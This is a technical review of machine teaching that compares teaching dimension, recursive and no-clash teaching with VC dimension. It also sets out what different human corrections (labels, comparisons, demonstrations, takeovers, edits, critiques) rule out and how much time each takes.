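# Human corrections for machine learners: how few are needed and which ones to give

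## Background: learners, teachers and kinds of correction

Machine learning systems get much of their behaviour from people who correct them. A correction is any human input that indicates how a system's output or behaviour should differ, such as a label on a photograph, a choice between two answers, a push on a robot's arm or a paragraph of criticism. Overseers can check only a small share of what these systems do, and can correct only part of what they check. They therefore need to know which corrections are worth giving and how few could be enough.

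For a long time, the usual approach was to collect a great many human labels. ImageNet, a collection of photographs for training image classifiers, holds roughly 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories. According to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, the labelling took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. Few tasks can get that much labour, and for some, only one person knows the right behaviour, either a specialist or the user who wants it. Two lines of research try to use fewer labels. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person should label. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right rule works out the smallest set of training data that will lead a particular learner to it.

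### Learner, target and version space

The learner is the system that the corrections change. The teacher is whoever gives the corrections, and either knows the right behaviour or can at least recognise it. A teacher of an AI system is called an overseer. The concept class is the set of rules the learner might adopt, and the target is the rule the teacher wants. For example, a mail filter might give each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and block every message that scores at or above some cut-off. Its concept class is the set of all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and the target might be 0.30.

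Each labelled example can rule out some cut-offs. The rules that agree with every example so far make up the version space, which Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write as VS(D) = {θ ∈ Θ : θ is consistent with D}, where Θ is the concept class and D the training data. Suppose the teacher marks a message scoring 0.2 as harmless and one scoring 0.6 as spam. The version space shrinks to the cut-offs above 0.2 and no higher than 0.6. A further spam label at 0.9 would rule out nothing more, since every remaining cut-off already blocks that message. For this type of learner, the value of a correction depends only on what it removes from the version space, regardless of the teacher's effort.

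The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a concept class is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can block or pass any single message, but no cut-off blocks the lower-scoring of two messages and passes the higher-scoring one, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that block everything between two bounds can treat two messages in all four ways, but they cannot block the outer two of three messages and pass the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Flat boundaries (hyperplanes) in a space of d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

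The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs. With clean labels and a target inside the concept class, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) puts the worst-case requirement, up to constant factors, between (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) and (1/ε)(d log(1/max{ε, δ}) + log(1/δ)). Here d is the VC dimension, ε is the tolerable error (the share of new cases on which the learned rule and the target disagree), and δ is the chance of exceeding that error. A linear classifier with 1,000 input features has d = 1,001, so at an error of 0.01 it may need on the order of 100,000 random examples. Choosing the examples instead of drawing them at random can greatly reduce the number needed, even for a very simple class.

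### One threshold, learned three ways

The standard example, which Zhu and colleagues also use, is learning a threshold on a line. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every label is correct, and the learner picks a threshold that fits all the examples it has received. Its error is the distance between its threshold and the true one. An error of up to 0.01 is acceptable in this example.

With n random examples, the average spacing between neighbours is about 1/n. The true threshold could lie anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/n. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 examples on average. However, if the learner always puts its threshold at the lowest positive example, its error exceeds 0.01 whenever no example falls in the stretch of length 0.01 just above the true threshold. The probability of this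 is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% at 100 examples and drops below 5% at 299.

A learner that can choose which labels to request can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It first requests the label at 0.5. If the answer is positive, the threshold cannot lie above 0.5, so it asks next at 0.25, and so on. After n questions the interval has length 2⁻ⁿ, which is 0.0156 after six questions and 0.0078 after seven, so seven questions are enough. The same method works on a set of existing cases. *Activized Learning* (2011) calculates that log₂(m) + 1 label requests match the accuracy of m random labels, so eight requests match the accuracy of 128 random labels.

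A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples. For a target of 0.30 the teacher shows a negative example at 0.295 and a positive one at 0.305, and every threshold that fits both lies within 0.01 of the target. Tightening the error to 0.001 raises the number of random examples to about 1,000 and the number of questions to ten. The teacher still needs two, only closer together. (For a whole concept class, the size of the smallest set of examples that pins down its hardest rule is the teaching dimension.)

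Two examples contain no redundancy, so the learner cannot detect a wrong label. If the teacher mislabels 0.295 as positive, the learner may settle on any value from 0 to 0.295. A hundred random examples would at least contradict the mistake.

### What each kind of correction rules out, and what it costs

Labels suit classifiers, but people can correct robots and language models in other ways, and comparing these requires a common measure. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one by treating every correction as a choice among options. The learner tries to infer a reward function, a numerical score for how good each possible behaviour is. If the person chooses perfectly, the learner can rule out any reward function that scores a rejected option above the chosen one. A softer version allows for human error by assuming that the probability of choosing an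 option rises exponentially with its reward, so a correction makes some reward functions less likely without ruling them out. In both versions, what the learner can infer from a correction depends on what else the person could have chosen.

A label removes every rule that would treat that one case differently, and it is easy to give. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reports a study in which 144 online participants corrected either a simulated lunar lander or a set of image captions. Each person used four methods: giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing between two candidates, giving a demonstration, and marking the best part of a candidate. Participants found thumbs and demonstrations the least taxing. Marking the best part was slowest and felt hardest in both tasks. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the tasks were deliberately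 simple and because reaction times on a side task, meant to measure mental load objectively, did not agree with participants' reports.

A comparison, in which the person picks the better of two behaviours, gives a single constraint. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, that constraint is a flat cut through the space of possible weights, and the first comparison removes half of the space. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information, and less if the answer is predictable. Comparisons are the quickest feedback to give only when the candidates are short. For the passage-level summaries in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators spent about 2.5 minutes reading, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. Making three comparisons per passage spread out the reading time, so each comparison took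 about 2.3 minutes in total, against 6.5 for a written summary. In the lunar lander task, where each comparison meant watching two videos, participants took longer over comparisons than over demonstrations.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs or writes out the right behaviour. It ranks above every alternative the teacher could have produced, so one demonstration imposes many constraints. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal past a rug. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out the reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but does not settle the value of the goal. A demonstration rules out those functions too, along with the ones that count the goal as bad or a dirty rug as good.

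In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the reward when the learner received only five corrections of each kind in a small grid world. They also proved that the order reverses when corrections are unlimited. Comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best behaviour above the others from the same starting point. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found in experiments that demonstrations were best to request early on and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

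The time needed to collect demonstrations is easy to underestimate. *Zetta-RSR* (2026), a robot-training project, reports that two operators worked four eight-hour days to collect 600 demonstrations. That is 64 person-hours, or 6.4 person-minutes per demonstration. The recordings total 24 hours, and preparation, resetting the scene and breaks took the rest.

In a takeover, the person lets the learner act, seizes control when it goes wrong and hands control back afterwards. This rules out what the learner was planning to do at that moment, in a situation it got itself into. Ordinary demonstrations rarely cover such situations, because a competent demonstrator does not get into them. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) train on exactly these takeover segments, keeping only those from successful runs. Turning a robot off is a similar but cruder correction. Jeon and colleagues interpret it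 as a comparison between stopping there and carrying on, which provides narrow but sometimes the right information. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that the learner learned more from stops than from randomly drawn comparisons, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while the two paths in most random pairs did not differ in whether they touched it.

Takeovers usually require more time watching the robot than controlling it. *Zetta-RSR* reports 6 to 8.5 hours of supervision for 600 runs, including time when the operator did nothing, with one person supervising four robots. This is far less time than 600 demonstrations would take, although the robots first needed some demonstrations to learn any behaviour that could be supervised. Tang and Zhi use software to decide when the operator should intervene. It compares the robot's planned motion with past successes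 and calls the operator when the match is poor. Across nine real-world tasks, the operator spent substantially less time in control than further full demonstrations would have required.

An edit changes the learner's own output into something better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edited email draft provides three kinds of feedback. The new text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts shows that the new one is preferred to the old, and the amount of change measures how bad the draft was. These do not always agree. A user in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence, leaving a text that is better than the draft but still a poor example to imitate.

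The extra effort an edit takes depends on who makes it. Users who edit a drafted email need the email anyway, so their corrections take no extra effort. For hired annotators, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes direct editing as mentally demanding and hard to scale. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected edits and critiques from more than 7,000 annotators, found that editing suits only middling answers, because a perfect answer needs no changes and a useless one needs a complete rewrite. Some of its editors ignored the critiques they were supposed to follow and changed what they disliked. Those edits tended to shorten the text, probably because deleting is easier than writing.

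A written critique describes in words what is wrong. It can locate a fault, whereas a low accuracy score on an answer of several thousand words doesn't show which sentence was wrong. It can also cover many cases at once. For example, "Avoid the rug" rules out every path across the rug, including paths nobody has tried. Critiques can be hard to interpret, though. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues argue that the learner has to consider what else the person might have said.

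The time a critique takes varies with the task. In *MINT* (2023), one turn of written feedback to a language model took 96 seconds on average, or about $90 per 100 turns at the average American wage. On a summarising task, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports 61.5 seconds for a comparison, 182.5 for a critique and 195.5 for writing an ideal summary. When the output is that short, writing a critique saves little time over writing the right answer. With long answers, reading takes up most of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons. The extra 9% of time yielded nearly five complaints per answer, each tied to a specific passage. An annotator who has already read both answers should therefore probably do more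 than choose between them.

### Why teach a rule that somebody already knows

Teaching is needed even when the teacher already has the target, because most learners cannot be given it directly. The mail filter is an exception, since its owner could open the settings and type 0.30. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a geologist knows how to tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot transfer that knowledge directly into a student's head, and so picks out specimens. A neural network is similar, since its rule is spread over a great many numerical weights and nobody knows how to write "be tactful" into them. Writing down a reward function is hard too. Jeon and colleagues note that even an expert's best attempt will fail in some situations outside the ones it was designed for.

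Often the teacher cannot write the rule down. Zhu and colleagues describe a person who wants to extract certain information from web pages and can point to excellent examples of it, but does not know how to formulate a model that would find it. Misra and colleagues observe that people who use writing assistants may not list all their preferences in a prompt, and may not even be aware of them until a draft gets something wrong.

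The count of two corrections for the threshold assumes that the teacher already knows where the threshold is, because the examples must be placed at 0.295 and 0.305. A person who can judge any single message correctly, but has never put a number on the threshold, would first have to find it. The quickest way is the same halving search that the learner would have used, which takes about seven judgements, made in private, before the teacher can give the two corrections.

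## Working out the smallest number of examples that can suffice

Two well-placed examples were enough for the mail filter because together they excluded almost every other cut-off. Goldman and Kearns built a general measure on this idea in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992). A teaching set for a rule is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the concept class. If cut-offs and scores can only be multiples of 0.01, a harmless message at 0.29 and a spam message at 0.30 form a teaching set for the cut-off 0.30.

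### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

With TS(c) for the size of the smallest teaching set for a rule c, the teaching dimension of a concept class C is:

TD(C) = max {TS(c) : c ∈ C}

The definition assumes only that the learner settles on a rule that fits the examples, so the teacher doesn't have to know which algorithm the learner uses. The resulting count is pessimistic because it must be large enough for the hardest rule in the class and for the least helpful learner that still fits the examples.

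Teaching any rule in a class of N rules takes at most N − 1 examples, since the teacher can refute the wrong rules one at a time. Some very simple classes require all N − 1. Suppose a filter blocks at most one of 500 senders. The class has 501 rules, one for each sender and one that blocks nobody. The teacher can teach "block sender 37" with one blocked message from that sender, but teaching "block nobody" takes a permitted message from each of the 500 senders, because any sender left out might be the blocked one. With t senders instead of 500, the teaching dimension is t, but the VC dimension is 1 however large t is, because no rule blocks two senders.

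The two measures differ so much here because the VC dimension governs approximate learning, while a teaching set has to identify the target exactly. Any two rules in the class disagree on at most two senders, which is 0.4% of the mail if all senders write equally often. A learner that may get 1% of the mail wrong therefore needs no examples, and the 500 examples only remove an error of at most 0.4%. Goldman and Kearns mention a looser variant in which the teacher only has to exclude rules that are not close to the target. That is probably the better goal for most practical purposes, but the exact version is easier to analyse and most of the theory uses it.

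Teaching can also take far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, and each labels positive one item that no other rule does. Ten further items have labels that spell out the rule's number in binary. These ten items can take every pattern of labels, so the VC dimension is 10. But one example is enough to teach any rule, because the rule's own item, labeled positive, rules out all the others.

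For a class of N rules with VC dimension d, Goldman and Kearns proved bounds in both directions:

d / log₂N ≤ TD ≤ d + N − 2ᵈ

The lower bound holds because d is never more than log₂N and TD is at least 1. For the upper bound, the teacher first labels d items that the class can label in all 2ᵈ ways. Only one of those patterns is right, so these labels eliminate at least 2ᵈ − 1 wrong rules. The teacher then rules out the remaining wrong rules, at most N − 2ᵈ of them, with one example each. For the 500 senders, the upper bound is 1 + 501 − 2 = 500, which is the exact value of TD. For most large classes the upper bound is useless because N is much larger than the other terms.

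In the sender example, all the difficulty comes from one rule, "block nobody". Without it, the teaching dimension falls from 500 to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved more generally that if a class of N rules has a teaching dimension of at least N − k, removing one suitable rule lowers it to k or less.

### Conjunctions, counted three ways

Most rules that people want to teach have more structure than a list of senders. A conjunction, for example, requires certain features to have certain values and ignores the rest. Suppose an expense form has 16 yes/no fields, and a company approves a claim exactly when "receipt attached" is yes and "over the limit" is no. For each field, a conjunction can require yes, require no, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 possible rules. In this example, the number of fields is n = 16, and the number that matter is r = 2.

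Goldman and Kearns give a procedure that teaches this rule with four examples:

1. Show an approved claim with a receipt, within the limit, and with "no" in the other 14 fields. Every field is now either irrelevant or required to have the value shown, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules.
2. Show a second approved claim with the same two relevant values but "yes" in the other 14 fields. None of the fields that changed can matter. Four rules remain.
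3. Take the first claim, change only the receipt field, and show that the company rejects it. The receipt must matter, and two rules remain.
4. Take the first claim again, change only the limit field, and show that the company rejects this one too. Only the target is left.

If eight fields matter, the two approved claims leave 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each of eight rejected claims then halves that number, so the total is ten examples. In general, a target rule with r relevant fields needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, where n is the number of fields on the form. The n + 1 applies when every field matters, because there is then no irrelevant field to change in a second approved claim. With 16 fields, the hardest targets need 17 examples, which is the teaching dimension of the whole class. Irrelevant fields don't add to the number of examples, so a rule about two fields would still take four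 examples on a form with 1,600 fields.

No smaller set of examples would suffice. If some field is irrelevant, the teacher has to rule out both "must be yes" and "must be no" for it, which takes two approved claims because each shows only one value. At least r rejected claims are also needed. With only r − 1, we could pick, for each one, a relevant field that has the wrong value in that claim. A rule that requires the right values in only the picked fields would reject all of these claims and accept all the approved ones. But it would have at most r − 1 requirements, so the examples would fit a rule other than the target.

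A learner can also find the rule by asking. Given one approved claim, it changes one field at a time and requests the label of each altered claim. A rejection means the field matters. This takes 16 questions, or 17 labels with the first claim, whatever r is. A teacher needs 13 fewer labels than this when two fields matter and seven fewer when eight do, but just as many when all 16 do. Goldman and Kearns showed that no method of asking can use fewer labels than the teaching dimension in the worst case, because the labelled examples that let a learner identify the target are themselves a teaching set. Somebody also has to supply the first approved claim. If people filled in the fields at random, one claim in four would satisfy a two-field rule, but only one in 256 an eight-field rule.

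With random examples the count is much higher. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* uses the same comparison to show how strong optimal teaching is. A rule with an error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding up this bound over all N rules shows that (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to exclude every such rule with probability 1 − δ. For the expense form, with 5% error and 95% confidence, this gives 20 × (16 ln 3 + ln 20) = 411.5, so 412 labels are enough. A learner will often do well with fewer, but the 412 labels only guarantee a rule that is right on 95% of claims, while the four or ten chosen examples identify the target exactly.

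The 43 million rules do not include "approve nothing", and adding it would raise the teaching dimension from 17 to 65,536. Some conjunctions approve only a single combination of the 16 fields, so to teach "approve nothing" the teacher would have to show the company rejecting every combination. The same difficulty arose with the 500 senders. A small addition to what the learner considers possible can therefore greatly increase the number of corrections needed.

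Results for other classes vary just as widely. To teach a rule that accepts everything inside a box on a d-dimensional grid, Goldman and Kearns need 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners as positive examples, and one negative example just outside each face. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that short formulas built only from "and" and "or" have a teaching dimension that grows exponentially. Some rules are quick to write down but would take more examples than anybody could give. For such a rule, a written correction would take far less effort, provided that the learner can use it.

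### Finding a smallest teaching set

The procedure for conjunctions relies on the structure of that class. When the class is just a list of rules, the teacher has to search for the fewest examples that together exclude all the wrong rules. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to the set-cover problem, where the wrong rules are the objects to cover and each example covers the rules it excludes. Finding a smallest teaching set is therefore NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. It stays NP-hard even if each item is positive under at most three of the rules.

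The usual remedy is a greedy method. The teacher picks the example that excludes the most wrong rules, then the one that excludes the most of those still left, and so on until only the target remains. The resulting set can be larger than necessary. Suppose there are six wrong rules. Example A excludes rules 1, 2 and 3, example B excludes rules 4, 5 and 6, and example C excludes rules 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method starts with C and then has to add both A and B, although A and B alone would have been enough.

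However, the greedy set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of wrong rules. For the expense form that factor is about 18, a weak guarantee, but the method still finds the minimum of four or ten examples, even though nothing in it is specific to conjunctions. Its first choice is an approved claim, its second is the same claim with all the irrelevant fields reversed, and each later choice is a rejected claim that differs from an approved one in a single relevant field.

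In some classes, almost any sensible choice of examples works. A parity rule, for instance, checks whether an odd number of some chosen features are present. Any example that excludes even one of the remaining wrong parity rules excludes at least half of them. With 16 features there are 65,536 parity rules, and 16 such examples always suffice. Goldman and Kearns proved this for every class closed under "exclusive or", meaning that for any two rules in the class, the class also contains the rule that is positive exactly where they disagree.

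In practice, the length of the list is a greater obstacle. A computer can check 43 million rules, but a form with 100 fields allows about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions. Goldman and Kearns asked whether the search is easier when the rules have a short description that the teacher can exploit. It clearly is for conjunctions, but Servedio showed that it isn't in general, since finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard even for rules that accept a case when two linear classifiers both accept it.

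### Coding tricks and smarter learners

So far the learner has drawn no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. A learner that does so can manage with fewer, but some ways of doing it are a form of cheating called collusion. In the simplest, described in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026), teacher and learner agree in advance how to number the rules and the examples, and the teacher conveys rule i by showing example i. There are 65,536 ways to fill in the expense form and more than two billion pairs of filled-in forms, so two forms would be enough to identify any of the 43 million rules. The learner would look up the pair in a codebook and ignore whether the company approved the claims. A learner without the codebook would learn almost nothing from the two forms.

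A definition of honest teaching has to exclude codebooks without forbidding all inference from the teacher's choices. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, describe Goldman and Mathias's 1996 criterion as the most commonly accepted. It requires a learner that has settled on a rule to keep that rule when given further examples consistent with it. The codebook fails this test because, if the teacher adds a third correctly labelled form, the learner has a different set to look up and may arrive at a different rule.

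Recursive teaching is a legitimate way to use fewer examples. Teacher and learner agree on an order for the rules, and each rule's examples only have to distinguish it from the rules that come later. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) defines a teaching plan as a sequence (c₁, S₁), …, (c_N, S_N) in which each Sₜ is a teaching set for cₜ within the remaining class {cₜ, …, c_N}. The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the size of the largest teaching set in the plan that makes this size smallest. To build such a plan, the teacher starts with the rules that are easiest to teach, removes them from the class, and repeats this with the rest.

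For the 500 senders, the plan begins with the rules that block somebody, each of which can be taught with one blocked message. That leaves only "block nobody", which needs no example because the learner can assume the teacher would have shown a blocked sender if there were one. The RTD is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 500.

Conjunctions have an RTD of 2. The plan takes the rules with the fewest requirements first and teaches each with the two approved claims from the procedure above. Those claims fit only the target rule and rules with some of its requirements but not all, which the plan has already removed. A learner following the plan therefore assumes that everything the two approved claims have in common is required. The eight-field rule then needs two examples instead of ten, but only if the learner makes this assumption. A learner that prefers the rule with the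 fewest requirements would conclude from two approved claims that the company approves everything.

No-clash teaching lets the learner infer still more. The teacher assigns each rule a set of examples, and two rules clash if each fits the other's set as well as its own. The no-clash teaching dimension (NCTD) is the smallest possible size of the largest set in an assignment without clashes. The smallest useful illustration has two items, A and B, and four rules, one for each way of labelling them.

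| Rule | Label of A | Label of B | Ordinary teaching set | Set in a recursive plan | No-clash set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | A−, B− | A−, B− | A− |
| 2 | − | + | A−, B+ | A− | B+ |
| 3 | + | + | A+, B+ | B+ | A+ |
| 4 | + | − | A+, B− | none | B− |
| Largest set | | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the teacher shows that A is negative. Rules 1 and 2 both fit, but the learner knows that the teacher would have shown that B is positive to teach rule 2, so it chooses rule 1. If it later learns that B is negative, it still chooses rule 1, as Goldman and Mathias's criterion requires. The recursive plan can't teach these rules with one example each, because the example for whichever rule comes first would have to rule out the other three.

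No form of teaching that meets the criterion and presents its examples as a single batch can need fewer examples than no-clash teaching. Every recursive plan is also free of clashes, since the set for an earlier rule never fits a later one, so NCTD ≤ RTD ≤ TD in every class. Khazaliya and Kuske proved that one example per rule is enough for any class of up to five rules, and that deciding whether a larger class has an NCTD of 1 is NP-complete. The practical value of no-clash teaching is also doubtful. A person could explain a convention such as "Whatever the approved claims share is required" to a colleague, but a no-clash assignment may have no such summary, in which case teacher and learner would both need the whole table.

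### How teaching numbers compare with the VC dimension

The VC dimension is almost useless for predicting TD, as the example of the senders showed, but it does limit RTD. Doliwa and colleagues proved that the RTD is 1 whenever the VC dimension is 1, and that it is at most the VC dimension in any class where the overlap of two rules is always also a rule in the class. For general classes, they used the fact that the RTD equals the number of examples needed to teach the easiest rule in a subclass, maximized over all subclasses. The RTD can therefore be bounded by showing that every class of VC dimension d contains at least one rule with a small teaching set. The teacher can teach that rule first, remove it, and apply the same result to the remaining rules, because removing rules never raises the VC dimension.

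Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) trace the progress on this question. Kuhlmann showed in 1999 that one example is enough for the easiest rule when d = 1. A 2015 bound, of the order of d·2ᵈ·log log N, still grew with the number of rules N. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2016) removed the dependence on N in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, which left d·2ᵈ. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) reduced this to O(d²), meaning at most a fixed multiple of d², in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*. With d = 20, d·2ᵈ is about 21 million and d² is 400, although the bounds also depend on their fixed multiples.

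The RTD can exceed the VC dimension. The smallest class in which it does so has ten rules over five items, and Doliwa and colleagues credit it to Manfred Warmuth. If the items are arranged in a circle, five of the rules mark two neighbouring items as positive, and the other five mark two neighbours and the item opposite them. The VC dimension is 2, but any two labelled examples fit either two or three of the rules. For example, two neighbouring positive items fit both the rule that marks only those two and the rule that also marks the item opposite. Even the easiest rule therefore needs three examples, and the RTD is 3. With n separate copies of the circle, the VC dimension is 2n and the RTD is 3n, so the ratio stays at 3/2. Chen and colleagues later found classes with a VC dimension of 3k and an RTD of 5k, which raises the ratio to 5/3.

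Nobody knows whether the RTD is always at most some fixed multiple of the VC dimension. In May 2026, Simon and Telle still listed this as a big open problem, with the quadratic bound as the best available. Some families do have a linear bound. For example, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) shows that a family of rules for dividing a network in two has an RTD of at most 2d + 2. Simon and Telle also discuss subset teaching, which never needs more examples than the VC dimension or the RTD, whichever is smaller. But subset teaching replaces Goldman and Mathias's criterion with other safeguards against coding tricks, so it doesn't settle the question for teaching that meets their criterion.

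Researchers conjecture a stronger bound for NCTD, that it never exceeds the VC dimension. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof for all finite classes, but the proof is wrong. Their procedure examines every set of d labelled items, where d is the VC dimension. If a set fits exactly one rule, it becomes a teaching set for that rule. The procedure then removes every rule that has received a set and repeats with the rest. The argument needs each round to remove at least one rule, and Liu and Li reason that otherwise the VC dimension would be greater than d.

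If that were so, the order in which the procedure removes rules would be a recursive teaching plan, because each rule's set of examples distinguishes it from all the other rules still present. No rule in the plan would need more than d examples, so the RTD could never exceed the VC dimension. Warmuth's class is a counterexample. With d = 2, every pair of labels fits at least two of its ten rules, so the procedure can't remove any rule in the first round.

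The conjecture itself has not been refuted, and Warmuth's class satisfies it. A teacher can teach a rule that marks two neighbours by showing those two items as positive. For a rule that marks three items, the teacher can show the opposite item and the first of the two neighbours going clockwise. Each pair of examples also fits one other rule, but that rule's own pair never fits the first rule, so no two rules clash and two examples are enough. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still described the general question as open. They proved the inequality for one family, in which each rule consists of a point in a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) together with its direct neighbours. Two examples always suffice for this family. For arbitrary classes, the best known upper limit on NCTD is the quadratic one that follows from the limit on RTD.

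### Compressing labelled data

In a related problem called sample compression, a compressor receives a labelled sample of any size and keeps only a few examples, perhaps with a short string of extra bits. A reconstructor must then use these to produce a rule that fits the entire sample. If the target is a rectangle, the compressor can keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples. The smallest rectangle containing these examples classifies every point in the sample correctly.

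Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d is always enough. For a long time the best general bound was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits suffice. An AI system built on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without human hints for about $344, and the human authors simplified it.

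The theorem has less to do with teaching than it appears to. If the sample contains every item in a finite domain, the few examples that the compressor keeps do identify the target. However, the compressor and reconstructor share an arbitrary numbering of all the rules, and most of the kept examples are used to point to a place in that numbering, while their labels are ignored. The scheme doesn't guarantee that adding another correct example would leave the answer unchanged, so the theorem gives no bound on NCTD. For RTD, Hu and colleagues already had a slightly smaller bound. Cai and colleagues themselves note that a recursive teacher can choose examples from the whole domain and tailor the order of the rules to the class, whereas a compressor has to work with the sample it gets.

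The theorem doesn't help set a labelling budget either, because the constants in the proof are huge: even for d = 1, a single round of the construction may add 262,144 examples. The reconstructed rule is also a weighted vote among rules, so it may not belong to the concept class. Chernikov (2026) showed in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that the reconstructor can always return a member of the class, but the size of the scheme is again exponential in d. The linear conjecture remains open.

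### Teaching a learner to generate

All the teaching counts above are for classifiers that have to identify the target exactly. A system that writes text has an easier task in one respect, because it can produce valid output without knowing everything that is valid. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, October 2026) extended teaching sets to this case. In its model, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner sees valid strings one after another and has to name an infinite set of strings that it would generate. A teaching set is a finite set of strings such that, once they have all appeared, the learner succeeds from then on, whatever the order of the rest.

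The number of strings needed depends on what counts as success. If the output only has to be valid, one string is enough for any collection of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mansouri and colleagues attribute this result to earlier work and add two stricter goals. A stable learner must also eventually stop changing its output. A certifiable learner must produce an output that is valid in every language that fits the strings it has seen, so that those strings are enough to establish validity. For some collections, the stricter goals need teaching sets that are larger by any chosen margin. A learner may therefore need many more examples to certify its output than to get it right. These results put no limit on the learner's computing power and give no counts for actual language models.

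## Choosing examples for a given learner and task

The teaching dimension assumes a learner that may choose any rule consistent with the examples. Most learners are more predictable, because their training algorithm picks one particular rule, and a teacher who knows the algorithm can teach the same concept class with fewer examples. Suppose the mail filter's cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, and the target is exactly 0.30. If the learner may pick any cut-off that fits, no finite set of examples is enough, because some gap always remains between the highest-scoring harmless message and the lowest-scoring spam. If the learner puts its cut-off in the middle of that gap, a harmless message at 0.2 and a spam message at 0.4 teach it the target exactly. If it puts the cut-off at the lowest-scoring spam message, a single spam message at 0.30 is enough.

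### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine teaching treats the learner's algorithm as a constraint on the teacher. If A is the algorithm, D the training data and θ* the target parameters, the teacher has to solve:

minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η · cost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

The first term measures how far what the learner learns, θ̂, is from the target. The cost can be a number of examples or hours of work, and η sets how much error one unit of cost is worth. Suppose the filter that splits the gap stays at 0.5 until it has an example of each type. Without teaching, its error is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Two examples remove that error but add 2η, so teaching is worthwhile only if η is below 0.02.

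*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses a variant that fixes the acceptable error and minimises the teaching effort. It measures error by how much worse the learner performs, since different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In either form, the teacher can't try every data set, because a pool of 100 candidate examples has about 10³⁰ subsets and evaluating each one means training the learner on it. Practical methods therefore rely on the structure of a particular type of learner.

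### Linear learners

A linear learner computes a weighted sum of an input's features and usually adds a constant, called the offset. Training minimises the total loss on the examples plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which keeps the weights w small. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) derives the number of examples needed to teach three common linear learners: ridge regression, which predicts numbers, and support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, which classify. The table gives the results for learners with an offset and a target whose weights w* are not all zero.

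| Learner | Examples needed for the exact weights | The same, if λ‖w*‖² = 9 | Examples needed for the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2 | 2 | not applicable |
| SVM | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 10 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.557⌉ | 34 | 2 |

The brackets mean rounding up, and the two longer formulas may be one too high. Both classifiers need more examples when the target weights are large, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and each example can counter it only by a limited amount. In ridge regression the label can be any number, so the teacher can make one example's effect as large as needed. A classifier's exact weights often don't matter, because halving all the weights and the offset doesn't move the boundary. The teacher can then aim for a scaled-down version of the target that needs only two examples.

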